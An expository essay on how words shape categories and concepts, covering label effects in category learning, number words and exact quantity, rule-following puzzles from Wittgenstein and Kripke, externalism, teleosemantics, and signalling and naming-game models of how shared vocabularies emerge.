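Names can also make learning harder. Brojde, Porter and Colunga (2011), in *Words can slow down category learning*, propose that words direct attention to the features that have usually mattered for naming things. For solid objects, this is mostly shape. Cups and bowls have different names mainly because their shapes differ, while a cup of any colour is still a cup. Labels should therefore help people sort objects by shape, but distract them when they need to ignore it. Brojde and colleagues found that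 labels slowed learning when the categories depended on texture or brightness.

Ivanova and Hofer (2020), in *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. An *overhypothesis* is an assumption about categories in general that a learner applies to a new one. In the model, the learner estimates each category's average shape and average material from examples, but starts with expectations about how much these averages will differ between categories.

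Let τ be the standard deviation of the learner's expectations about each category's average on some dimension, and let *r* be the correlation between the averages the learner expects for the two categories. The expected difference between the averages then has a standard deviation of

τ√(2(1 − *r*)).

If *r* is 0, this is about 1.4τ, so the learner is open to a large difference. If *r* is 0.99, it is only about 0.14τ, so the learner expects the categories to be almost the same on that dimension and needs more evidence to conclude that they differ. In the model, a label makes the learner more open to differences in shape and less open to differences in material. Simulated learners with labels learned faster when shape separated the categories and slower when material did, but all ended up equally accurate.

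The model reproduces both the benefit in the original alien experiment and the harm that Brojde and colleagues found. But the benefit depends on how the model converts a preference for one dimension into a correlation. When Ivanova and Hofer used a simple linear conversion, labels no longer gave a significant advantage for shape, although they still did some harm when material mattered. The model also assumes that people have no preference for shape without labels, which Ivanova and Hofer acknowledge is a simplification.

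It is harder to explain why a label would help with striped eyes. The tilt and spacing of stripes don't usually determine what we call something, so past naming gives little reason to prefer either. Mertens and Colunga noticed that people found tilt harder to learn than spacing, and labels might help mainly with difficult tasks. However, Althaus (2020), in *When do labels facilitate category learning in adults?*, gave 128 people striped patches in categories that were easy, moderately hard or difficult to separate. Labels sped up learning by a similar amount at every level.

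### How a label could change what people see

Gary Lupyan, one of the researchers behind the original alien experiment, later proposed the *label-feedback hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, a name affects how a person perceives things as well as what they call them. In the case of the aliens, it would work like this:

1. The learner meets the word "leebish" together with many aliens. The word stays the same while the aliens vary.
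2. Features that most leebish aliens share, such as a rounded base, become strongly linked to the word. Features that vary from one alien to the next become only weakly linked to it.
3. When the learner sees another alien with a rounded base, the base activates the word, even if nobody says it.
4. The word in turn activates the features most strongly linked to it. This feedback combines with the signal from the eyes, so the learner's brain represents the alien as more typical of its kind than it is.

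As a result, two leebish aliens should look more alike, and a leebish alien and a grecious one should look more different. Scott, Foley and Bozic (2025), in *Labelling and iconicity facilitate visual categorisation and discrimination*, explain that the effect should be strongest for typical members of a category because they have more of the features the word activates.

The hypothesis also explains why a word might work better than other cues. *Linguistic labels cue biological motion perception and misperception* points out that a sound or a picture belongs to a particular example. A recorded bark comes from a dog of some size in some mood, while the word "dog" applies to all dogs. In the experiments in *Making the Invisible Visible*, hearing a verbal cue helped people detect what they were shown next, but seeing a visual cue did not.

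Mertens and colleagues tested whether labels had changed how students saw the aliens. Between rounds of learning, students saw two aliens for a fifth of a second and judged whether they were identical. Differences in tilt were equally large between aliens of the same kind and aliens of different kinds. Students with labels noticed 80% of the differences between aliens of different kinds and 76% of those between aliens of the same kind, while students without labels noticed 79% of both. Label feedback predicts this pattern, but the benefit of labels was significant in only one of the three rounds.

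The researchers also recorded the students' brain activity. With labels, the patterns for two aliens of the same kind were more alike, relative to the patterns for aliens of different kinds. This effect showed up only at certain moments, all more than half a second after the alien appeared. Mertens and colleagues suggest that labels affected a late stage, such as judging which category the alien belonged to, rather than basic vision. They chose which moments to test by looking for the largest effects, which makes a chance result more likely.

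*Semantic influences on object detection* notes that earlier experiments supporting the hypothesis often paired a word with the same picture many times. After enough repetitions of "umbrella" with one picture of an umbrella, a person might respond to a familiar curve or edge without recognising an umbrella. To avoid this, experimenters need to use many different pictures for each word.

Some proponents of label effects expected naming to make people represent things as more typical, so that in memory experiments they would remember a slightly unusual green as closer to a standard green. *Representational shifts made visible* reports no such shift. It suggests that the labels made people attend more closely to hue and so remember it more accurately, and it argues that this is still compatible with the label-feedback hypothesis. But if the hypothesis allows for both distorted and more accurate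 memories, neither result can count against it unless it specifies when to expect each.

Labels could also help people learn without feeding back into perception. In 2010, Michael Ramscar and colleagues reported that people learned the features that distinguish categories better when they saw each object before its label rather than after it. When the object comes first, the learner can use its features to predict the label, and wrong predictions weaken the influence of features that the categories share. The alien experiments also showed each object before its label. Viviani, Ramscar and Wonnacott (2024) repeated the comparison in two online experiments, and their results only partly matched the original ones.

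Timing could help separate these explanations. *Neurolinguistic Relativity* observes that label feedback requires words to influence perception from moment to moment, whereas learning names might cause lasting changes in the brain. If the influence is momentary, repeating irrelevant words during the task should weaken it, but a lasting change should remain.

### Names for features

The names discussed so far were for the categories themselves. People may also find a category easier to learn if they already have names for the features that define it. Zettersten and Lupyan (2020), in *Finding categories through words*, taught people to sort circles made of three coloured segments into boxes A and B. The colour of one segment always determined the correct box. One group saw only colours that were easy to name, such as blue and orange. The other group saw colours that were hard to name, such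 as a dull yellow whose most common name, "mustard", was used less than 7% of the time.

To measure how nameable a colour was, Zettersten and Lupyan used almost three million responses from an online survey. If *N* people name a colour and *n*ᵢ of them use the *i*th name, its score is

*D* = Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1).

*D* is the probability that two people picked at random used the same name. Suppose six out of ten people say "red" and four say "pink". Then *D* is (30 + 12)/90, or 0.47. If the other four all use different names, *D* falls to 30/90, or 0.33, although "red" is equally popular in both cases.

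In the first experiment, people with easily named colours got 84% of trials right, compared with 68% for the other group. But easily named colours such as blue and orange may also be easier to tell apart, so Zettersten and Lupyan ran six more experiments with different controls. The table gives the size of the effect in standard deviations, calculated slightly differently when the same people learned both kinds of category.

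| Features | People recruited | Main control for other differences | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 50 | Similar average distance between the colours in a typical circle | 1.01 |
| Colours | 50 | As above, and the two decisive colours were closer together in the easily named set | 0.62 |
| Colours | 39 | As above, and everyone learned both kinds of category | 0.95 |
| New colours | 39 | Easily named colours were no further apart in any comparison that mattered | 0.93 |
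| Shapes | 48 | Similar numbers of points and edges | 1.12 |
| Shapes | 120 | Equally easy to tell apart in a separate test | 0.93 |
| Tangram shapes | 119 | The same shapes, rotated | 0.46 |

The last control is the strictest because rotating a shape can make it harder to name without changing its geometry. The effect was smallest there but remained. *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023) extended the research to 97 children aged four to six.

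Zettersten and Lupyan think names help by making hypotheses compact. "It is about redness" is easier to consider and test than "it is about that pinkish-purplish colour". Names may also help people remember which colours they have seen. In a separate test, people saw that two colours differed equally fast whether the colours were easy or hard to name, but they took about 30 milliseconds longer to confirm that two colours were identical when the colours were hard to name.

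These results complicate the contrast between rule-based and information-integration categories. For example, suppose each figure combines a horizontal line with a vertical one, and its category depends on how far each line has shifted. Someone who doesn't read the Roman alphabet may have to combine two measurements, while a reader of English may just notice that some figures look like a T and others like an L. So whether a category has a rule that is easy to state depends partly on the words and symbols a learner already knows, whereas theories such as COVIS usually take the available features for granted.

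### Do exact numbers need words?

A name that only speeds up learning is not essential to the concept. Exact numbers are a better candidate for concepts that people can't acquire without words or other symbols. Humans and many other animals can distinguish one, two and three things exactly and can estimate larger quantities. Researchers dispute whether people can think of exactly 17 things, as opposed to 16 or 18, without words or other symbols.

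Peter Gordon tested this in 2004 with the Pirahã of Brazil, whose language has words for roughly one, roughly two and many. When they had to match the number of objects in a set, they became inaccurate above three. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports that in later experiments the Pirahã succeeded at several exact-quantity tasks but had trouble when they had to remember larger sets. Someone can put a button beside each of seven visible nuts without any idea of seven, but if the nuts are hidden, that person needs some way to keep the exact quantity in mind.

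The Pirahã also differ from English speakers in much more than vocabulary. They may have little need for exact numbers or little interest in the experimenters' tasks. In 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language and communicated using gestures they had invented, known as *homesign*. These adults had jobs, used money and lived among people who counted. They held up fingers to communicate quantities, but above three they did not reliably hold up the right number, and they also made mistakes when matching sets. Living in a society that uses numbers was evidently not enough for them to represent larger numbers exactly. But homesigners lack much besides number words, including most schooling and conversation.

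Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, compared people within a single culture. The Tsimane' of Bolivia have number words built on tens, much like English, but some adults can count only to about 20, while others can count beyond 40. The researchers gave 30 people matching tasks and estimated where each person switched from exact matching to approximation. Each person's switch fell within the range they could count. People with a low counting limit did fairly well on simple matching, but in more complex tasks they seemed to start estimating once a quantity was larger than they could count.

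A general difference in ability or schooling could explain why people who count further do better overall, but it less easily explains why each person's exact matching stops within their own counting range. Causation could still run the other way if people learn a number word only after they have the concept. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* gives some evidence against this. In the Amazonian group it studied, people could almost always recite numbers beyond the largest set they could count out exactly on request, and children in the United States show the same pattern. The words therefore seem to come first, at least as a memorised list.

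Another study makes it doubtful that the symbols have to be words. In Australia's Northern Territory, Brian Butterworth and colleagues tested children whose languages, Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, have no words for large exact numbers. These children did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne, often using spatial strategies where the Melbourne children relied on words. Pitt and colleagues claim that people can represent large exact numbers only as far as they have mastered some set of symbols. As Young explains in the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, they allow for symbols other than words, such as the counters on an abacus. A spatial arrangement might also serve as a symbol if the child can remember and reproduce it. But if any remembered arrangement counts, the claim becomes hard to disprove.

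Researchers may also have underestimated how many number words some groups have. An earlier description of Awetý, another language of the Brazilian Amazon, credited it with only five or ten. da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, found that its speakers share a system of exactly 20. They asked 12 Awetý speakers to match rows of blocks, scattered blocks and recorded knocks, in quantities up to 20. The Awetý speakers did about as well as 12 speakers of Brazilian Portuguese. Pitt and colleagues would expect this, but the experiment did not go beyond 20, where the two groups might have differed. Some of the Awetý speakers also knew other languages with number words.

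### Thinking after losing language

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) that losing language does not mean losing the concepts we have words for. Some people with severe *aphasia*, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, can barely produce or understand a sentence, yet they can still do arithmetic, solve logical problems and work out what another person believes. Similarly, brain imaging of healthy people shows that the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little, if at all, when people do arithmetic or solve other problems that involve no language.

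This is strong evidence that thinking does not consist of silently talking to oneself. But these patients learned arithmetic while they still had language, so their abilities, like those of the patients who lost colour names, don't show that anyone could have acquired the concepts without words. Someone with aphasia may also still be able to use written numerals, which are themselves symbols.

Some kinds of categorisation do seem to suffer when people have trouble naming things. Zettersten and Lupyan cite several studies in which people with aphasia had trouble finding simple rules, and this trouble was linked to how badly they named things. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* describes one such study, by Lupyan and Daniel Mirman, which compared people with aphasia to healthy people with similar education. The patients had particular difficulty picking out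 objects by a single property, such as being red, and less difficulty when the members of a category had many things in common, as birds do. A name may be most useful when a person has to focus on one property of an object and ignore the rest.

Strokes rarely damage only one ability, however, so the patients might have had trouble controlling their attention as well as finding names. Experiments with healthy people avoid this problem. In one experiment by Lupyan, students chose the odd one out of three objects by a particular property, and did worse when they had to keep words in mind at the same time. But any demanding second task can make it harder to follow a rule, so the result supports a role for language only if an equally demanding task without words interferes less.

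Piantadosi and Gibson co-wrote both the Tsimane' study and the paper on aphasia, and the two conclusions are compatible. A person may need number words to learn to think about exactly 23 things, yet still be able to do arithmetic with 23 after losing most of their language to a stroke.

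## Can a concept keep its content without a community?

Someone who can still add after losing most of their language presumably thinks about 23 with the same concept as before. It is hard to say what makes it the same, and the same difficulty arises when anyone uses a concept twice, a week apart. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the two uses as separate instances of one mental representation, like two printed copies of a word. But a word can change its meaning, so we still need to explain why the second instance means what the first did.

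The problem is more serious for the tannery grader, who sorts hides into two piles without a word for the difference. Suppose the grader put one hide in the left pile last week and puts a very similar one in the right pile today. This may be a mistake, or the distinction may have changed. Nobody else sorts hides this way, so the grader has no one else's sorting to compare with.

### The name as a knot

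John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), argued that the mind assembles some complex ideas, which he called "mixed modes", from parts with no natural connection, and that the name is "the Knot, that ties them fast together". His example is the Latin word *triumphus*, for the procession that celebrated a Roman general's victory. Without the word, he thought, people could still have described what happened, but they would not have thought of it as one kind of thing.

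This applies less clearly to the grader, because if the hides in the left pile share some weakness, that weakness connects them whether or not anyone names it. Locke also had in mind a name "in common use", so the name that serves as his knot already depends on other people.

Andy Clark offers a modern version of this idea. In many neural-network models of memory, storing something new slightly changes what is already there, and recall depends on the context. This helps people learn from similar cases but makes it hard to return to exactly the same thought. *Language, embodiment, and the cognitive niche* (Clark, 2006) suggests that words anchor this fluid thinking because people can see, hear and repeat them. *Material Symbols* (Clark, 2006) compares a word to a spade, which helps a gardener dig without the body having to copy what the spade does.

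Clark describes several experiments in support:

- Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues asked adults to find an object in a room by combining the colour of a wall with the room's shape. They failed while repeating speech aloud, but succeeded while copying a rhythm with their hands, which was at least as demanding.
- Dehaene and colleagues trained Russian-English bilinguals on sums in one language. They were later faster at exact sums in that language, but the language made no difference to approximate ones.
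- Thompson and colleagues taught chimpanzees to link one plastic token with pairs of identical objects and another with pairs of different objects. Only chimpanzees with this training could then judge that two cups and two shoes show the same relation.

A stable sign can help a thinker combine cues or return to a thought. But if an explorer's use of "leebish" drifts a little each day, the same word comes to name a different category, and repeating it will not reveal the drift.

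### Thinking about a shade with no name

People can distinguish far more colours than they have words for. *Color-consciousness conceptualism* (Mandik, 2011) cites estimates of about ten million distinguishable colours, while English has eleven basic colour words. Gareth Evans doubted that people have a concept for every shade they can tell apart. John McDowell replied that they can think of a shade as "that shade" while looking at it. He added that this expresses a concept only if the thinker can keep the shade in mind afterwards, even briefly. For instance, someone might remember the colour of a rose and want to paint a wall the same colour.

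Diana Raffman and Sean Kelly object that people often cannot recognise a shade when they see it again. Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, imagines a person who can always tell two similar greens apart when they are side by side. The person is then shown one of the greens ten times, is asked each time whether it was the one on the left, and says yes five times and no five times. Kelly thinks something similar happens when someone prefers one of two paint chips, drops both, and cannot tell which was which.

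Mandik sets out Raffman's version using two blues that people can distinguish side by side but not one after the other:

1. The first blue, seen now, looks different from the second blue, seen a moment later.
2. To have a concept of the first blue, a person must be able to remember it until then.
3. If people have concepts for everything they experience, anyone who sees the first blue has a concept of it.
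4. People who cannot tell the second blue from the first have not remembered the first.

It follows that people can see the first blue without having a concept of it.

Philippe Chuard rejects the second step. He imagines a woman who has lost all memory of her own life. She cannot say whether a triangle is the shape she saw a minute ago, but she still recognises it as a triangle, so she has the concept. This example gives McDowell only limited support, because the woman can tell triangles from other shapes whenever she sees one, while someone looking at one of the two blues has no comparable way to tell which it is.

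Mandik rejects the first step instead. Seen alone, each blue may simply look light blue, and one may look darker than the other only when the two are side by side. Ordinary concepts such as "light blue" and "darker than" would then be enough, though Mandik treats this as a first approximation.

Textor (2009), in *Demonstrative Colour Concepts*, argues that memory can keep a thought directed at a shade even if the thinker could not recognise the shade again. Suppose you look at a paint chip, think "that shade is too dark for the hall", and put the chip away. You can then conclude that the shade is too dark for the stairs as well, and you are still thinking about the same shade.

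Textor's reply explains how someone can keep thinking about the same shade during a short piece of reasoning. It does not help someone who finds a chip a week later and wonders whether it is the same colour. If people cannot re-identify a shade, their grasp of it is a poor candidate for a latent concept, because it does not steadily guide what they do. But a customer who writes down the paint's code can order the same shade next year, even if they recognise it no better than before. The code works because the manufacturer keeps a recipe and mixes the paint to match.

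In *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, Settegast (2023) defends McDowell against what he takes to be the prevailing view, and gives shared standards a much larger role. He holds that concepts are abilities to follow rules, which people learn by taking part in practices with public criteria for success.

### The private diary

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a diarist who tries to follow a rule without any public criteria. The diarist wants to record a certain sensation that has no outward signs and that they cannot define in words. They concentrate on it, name it "S", and plan to write "S" on each day it occurs. A week later, they have a sensation that seems to be the same one, so they write "S" again. Wittgenstein argues that whatever seems right to the diarist will count as right, so it makes no sense to talk about being right.

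The diarist could try to compare the new sensation with a memory of the first. Wittgenstein thought this was like buying a second copy of the morning paper to check whether the first was true.

A. J. Ayer objected in 1954 that every check ends with somebody recognising something. A grader who asks a colleague about a hide still has to recognise the words of the answer. If people can recognise words correctly without a further check, perhaps the diarist can recognise a sensation correctly too. Ayer is right that checking has to stop somewhere, but nobody else can examine the diarist's sensation and disagree about it, as the colleague can with the hide.

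### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a problem that public objects do not solve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains it with a sum. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. They answer 125. A sceptic says that the answer should be 5, because by "+" they have always meant a different function, called *quus*:

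*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

| Sum | Answer if "+" means plus | Answer if "+" means quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 55 + 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |

Everything the person has done so far fits both functions. The sceptic grants that they remember all of it perfectly, and asks what fact about them made it true that they meant plus. They might answer that they learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. The sceptic can then ask whether by "count" they meant "quount", which agrees with counting in every case they have met so far.

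The grader faces the same problem when the first goatskin arrives at a tannery that has only handled cowhides. The grader's past sorting fits a rule that puts weak skins of any animal on the left equally as well as one that puts weak cowhides on the left and every goatskin on the right.

A natural answer is that what people mean depends on what they *would* say. If the person would always have answered 125, they meant plus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses several objections to this *dispositional* answer.

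One objection is that a person's dispositions are finite. Nobody has a disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so everything a person would say fits both addition and a function that gives 5 for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before anyone could take it there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be there and still be the same kind of object, whereas a person who could add such numbers would no longer be a finite biological being. Similarly, a person might beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen if they had a brain the size of the universe, but this does not give them the potential to win the world championship now.

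People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If they mean by "+" whatever function their answers fit, then 28 is not a mistake. Defenders of the dispositional view can try to count only the answers people would give in ideal conditions, but it is hard to say which conditions are ideal without first assuming which function the person means.

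Kripke mainly objects that dispositions concern what a person *will* say, while meaning concerns what they *should* say. Many philosophers now deny that meaning creates such obligations. The objection about mistakes is harder to avoid, because it assumes only that some answers are correct and others are not.

### What other people add

Kripke, writing on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up looking for a fact about the individual and instead describes when a community may say that someone means addition by "+". It may say this of Jones if Jones's answers agree with other people's often enough, especially for simple sums, and if Jones's mistakes look like mistakes in adding. Such judgments are useful in practice, for example in deciding whether to trust a grocer to count out five apples. Comparing answers in this way also explains how the person who forgets to carry can be wrong, since everyone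 else says that 19 + 19 is 38.

But a whole community can be wrong. If everyone forgot to carry, they would all answer 28, and the mistake would go unnoticed because they agreed. Defining the correct answer as the one most people would give only extends the dispositional account to more people. A community's dispositions are also finite, so they too fit more than one function.

Kripke's solution concerns only when people may *assert* that someone means plus, so it does not define correctness in this way. Boghossian argues that it still faces the problem, because people can follow or break a rule about when to assert something only if there are facts about following rules, and the sceptic has denied that there are any.

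A shared practice supplies a standard for correcting error, because other people can check Jones's answer and Jones can learn that what seemed right is not what the practice counts as right. But it does not supply a unique *extension*, the complete set of cases to which a word or distinction correctly applies. Two tanners who have always agreed about cowhides may disagree about their first goatskin, and their earlier agreement need not show which of them is following the old rule. According to George Wilson, people settle what they mean only over time. If so, there was no existing answer about the goatskin, and the tanners are deciding how far their distinction extends.

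People can also correct some errors alone. The grader can keep the hides for a few months and see which ones crack, and someone who is unsure of a sum can count marbles. These checks can show that a first impression was wrong, although the sceptic can still ask which rule the person is testing.

### Relying on others for a meaning

Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He knew much the same things about both trees, yet when he said "elm", he was talking about elms. Putnam explained this by a *division of linguistic labour*, in which speakers who cannot tell the trees apart rely on those who can. In the same way, a wine drinker who cannot taste tannins can still use "tannic" to refer to tannic wines.

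The physical world also helps fix what words refer to. Putnam imagined a planet like Earth except that a different substance, XYZ, takes the place of water. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses this example to explain *externalism*, the view that what a thinker refers to depends partly on facts outside the thinker. People on Earth use "water" to refer to H₂O, while their counterparts use it to refer to XYZ. Putnam added that this was already true in 1750, when no expert on either planet could have told the substances apart.

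If Putnam is right, a whole community can be wrong about whether something is water, because the standard comes from the substance as well as from what people say about it. But this does not answer Kripke's sceptic, who can ask what made the speakers mean that substance rather than anything that looks like it.

Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that other people's use of a word can affect what someone thinks. In his example, a patient who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts that he was wrong. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same physical history, in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. What he says is true there. Burge concludes that in the second community the man has no beliefs about arthritis, even though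 nothing inside him is different.

The patient gives up his belief and does not insist that he meant something else. This counts against the objection that he had his own concept of an ailment that affects thighs and merely used the wrong word for it.

To rely on experts in this way, a person needs a way to refer to what the experts mean. The patient can think of arthritis as whatever doctors call "arthritis". Kelly points out that nobody can acquire a concept of "that shade" this way, because a person must have seen the shade to have the concept. The grader can't defer to experts through a word either, because the grader has no word to use.

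But deference may not always need a word. An apprentice can copy how a master sorts hides, and move a hide to the other pile when the master shakes their head. The apprentice is trying to follow the master's distinction, although neither can name it. Chick sexers learned in much this way. Other people can therefore help to keep a latent concept stable before anyone names it.

### Being wrong when nobody notices

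On Ruth Millikan's theory, the grader can make mistakes even without a master, because the standard comes from what an ability is for. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped animals with hearts to survive, and a heart that fails to pump still has that function. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the theory, natural selection or learning establishes a pattern of behaviour, and the concept involved refers to the things that made the pattern successful.

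The desert ant is the simplest case. Desert ants can still estimate where their nest lies because such estimates guided earlier ants home. When someone moves an ant, its estimate becomes wrong, even if no ant ever notices. The estimate can be wrong in this way whether or not it is a concept.

Whether the grader can be wrong depends on how the sorting began. Suppose the grader tried several ways of sorting and kept the one that led to the fewest complaints about cracked leather. The sorting has the learned function of separating hides that crack sooner, and putting a sound hide in the left pile is a mistake even if nobody finds out. But if the piles never affected anything, the sorting has no such function, and the theory gives no reason to call any hide misplaced.

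The diarist's "S" also lacks a function until someone finds a use for it. Wittgenstein imagined the diarist discovering that their blood pressure rises whenever they have the sensation. If they keep writing "S" because it indicates a rise, then on Millikan's theory an "S" without a rise can count as an error. This standard concerns blood pressure rather than the sensation, and Wittgenstein remarked that it would then no longer matter whether the diarist had recognised the sensation correctly.

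In her 1990 article *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Millikan used the theory to answer Kripke's sceptic. Male hoverflies chase almost anything small that flies past, but a chase leads to offspring only if it ends with a female. This history fits the rule "catch females". It also fits "catch females until the year 2100, and then catch pebbles", but the part about pebbles doesn't help explain why the behaviour survived. Because too many rules fit past success, Millikan looks for the one that explains it.

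This excludes the strangest rules, but it may still leave more than one. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which for its ancestors were usually flies. Millikan would say that snapping at a lead pellet is a mistake, because the frog's ancestors survived by catching food. Jerry Fodor objected that if small dark things were nearly always flies, selection favoured catching small dark things as much as catching flies. If the frog is trying to catch small dark things, it makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet.

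The theory also has an odd consequence, illustrated by Donald Davidson's thought experiment about a double of himself created by chance. An exact copy of the grader, formed by accident this morning, would sort every hide as the grader does. But by Millikan's standard, nothing it did could yet count as a sorting mistake, because it has no history of selection or learning.

Function gives the grader some guidance about the first goatskin. If weak goatskins crack for the same reason as weak cowhides, whatever explains the grader's past success applies to them too, and they belong on the left. If goatskins stretch instead of cracking, the grader's past success may not determine which pile they belong in. The grader and the owner could still agree on a pile, and each could then correct the other.

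## How do groups settle on shared names?

The grader and the tannery's owner can discuss where goatskins should go because they already share a language. People can't have settled on their first words this way, since they would have needed words to do it. Bertrand Russell found it hard to imagine a parliament of speechless elders agreeing to call a cow a cow. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how people could come to share a signal without agreeing on one.

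### Lewis's signalling game

Suppose the grader now works with a cutter in another room. Half the hides are weak and half are sound. The grader can tell them apart and hangs a red or a blue tag on each one. The cutter sees only the tag, and makes either a lining or a saddle. Weak hides should become linings and sound ones saddles. Both workers earn 1 each time the cutter makes the right thing, and nothing otherwise.

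This is a signalling game with two states (weak and sound), two signals (red and blue) and two acts (lining and saddle). The expected payoff per hide is

½ × (payoff for a weak hide) + ½ × (payoff for a sound hide).

In code A, red means weak and blue means sound; code B is the reverse. If both workers use the same code, the cutter always makes the right thing, so their expected payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. If the grader uses A but the cutter reads the tags by B, every weak hide becomes a saddle and every sound one a lining, so their expected payoff is 0. If the cutter ignores the tags and makes only linings, it is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, sets out the payoffs for every combination. For the tannery, they are as follows.

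| | Cutter reads tags by A | Cutter reads tags by B | Cutter makes only linings | Cutter makes only saddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader uses A | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Grader uses B | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Grader always hangs red | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Grader always hangs blue | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

When both workers use A, if either changes alone, the payoff falls from 1 to ½ or 0. The same holds for B, so both codes are stable, and nothing in the game favours one over the other. If the grader always hangs red and the cutter makes only linings, neither would gain or lose by changing alone, so they could easily drift out of the habit.

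Lewis treated a shared code as a convention. Everyone follows it, expects others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as others do, although another code would have served as well. Lewis also required all this to be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes several objections. Tyler Burge, for example, imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their words are still conventional, even though they don't know that other words would do.

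Lewis thought people might settle on a code because it stands out. For example, to warn others about quicksand, you could sink a scarecrow into it up to the chest. Brian Skyrms objected that often no signal stands out, as with the red and blue tags. Huttegger adds that the scarecrow works as a warning only for someone who already takes it to represent a person, which is the kind of understanding the theory is supposed to explain.

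Trial and error may be enough, however. Suppose the cutter receives hides from many graders, and a share *p* of them use code A. Reading the tags by A earns *p* on average and reading them by B earns 1 − *p*, so cutters do better with A whenever *p* is even slightly above ½. Once cutters read tags that way, the other graders have a reason to switch to A. Huttegger proves that a population evolving under selection does not stay in a state where it communicates nothing. It can get stuck with a code that conveys only part of the information, but random drift can then move it away from that code.

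### The naming game

Lewis's players choose from a fixed set of signals. In the *naming game*, which Luc Steels developed in the 1990s, they invent the words as well. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, reduced the game to very simple rules. At the start, no agent has a word for the object in question. Each game then goes like this:

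1. Two agents meet at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker utters one of the words it has stored for the object, picking at random if it has several. If it has none, it invents one.
3. If the hearer does not have this word, the game fails and the hearer stores it.
4. If the hearer has the word, the game succeeds and both agents delete all their other words for the object.

With three agents, A, B and C, one possible run is:

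| Game | Speaker and hearer | Word | Result | A's words | B's words | C's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | miro (new) | Failure | miro | miro | none |
| 2 | C to A | dax (new) | Failure | miro, dax | miro | dax |
| 3 | A to C | dax | Success | dax | miro | dax |
| 4 | B to A | miro | Failure | dax, miro | miro | dax |
| 5 | C to B | dax | Failure | dax, miro | miro, dax | dax |
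| 6 | A to B | dax | Success | dax | dax | dax |

In game 6, A could have picked "miro" instead. B had that word too, so A and B would both have deleted "dax", and C would have been the odd one out.

The group is certain to agree on one word eventually, though which word wins is a matter of chance. Once every agent has only that word, further games change nothing. Until then, there is always some chance that one agent will speak twice to each of the others and use the same word every time. In a group of *N* agents, this takes 2(*N* − 1) games and leaves everyone with only that word. If the chance of such a sequence is always at least *q*, the chance that the group still disagrees after *k* rounds of 2(*N* − 1) games is at most (1 − *q*)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows.

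In simulations, agents first invent many words, about one for every two agents. These words then spread, though most games still fail. Finally, one word takes over quite suddenly, more so in larger groups. Baronchelli (2017), in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, reports that the number of games needed grows roughly as *N*^1.5. A group four times as large therefore needs about eight times as many games, or twice as many per agent. Each agent must also store about twice as many words at the peak. If agents can play only with a few neighbours, the memory each one needs no longer grows with group size. But when the agents are arranged in a line, agreement takes far longer, with the number of games growing as *N*³.

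### From shared names to shared categories

The players of the naming game already agree about which object they are naming. But two people who both use the word "blue" may draw the line between blue and green in different places. In *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language*, Steels and Belpaeme therefore simulated agents that had to develop colour categories and words for them at the same time.

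In each game, two agents see the same four colours, taken from a set of 1,269 standard colour chips. The speaker has to draw the hearer's attention to one of them. It looks for a category that covers this colour but none of the other three. It then says the word it links most strongly to that category, or invents a word if it has none. The hearer points to the colour that best fits the word.

- If the hearer is right, both agents strengthen the category they used and its link to the word, and they weaken competing links.
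- If the hearer is wrong, the speaker points to the correct colour. Both agents weaken the link they used, and the hearer adjusts its categories or adds a new one.

Categories that help agents understand each other therefore tend to survive. Steels and Belpaeme compared these agents with two kinds that had no language. The first kind learned categories alone, by trying to distinguish one colour from three others. The second kind inherited their categories, and the agents best at distinguishing colours left slightly mutated copies of themselves. The table shows how much the agents' categories differed across five populations of each kind, where 0 means they were identical.

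| How agents acquired categories | Difference within a population | Difference between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 9.2–9.8 | 10.1–11.3 |
| Inheritance | 0.05–0.4 | 3.7–6.3 |
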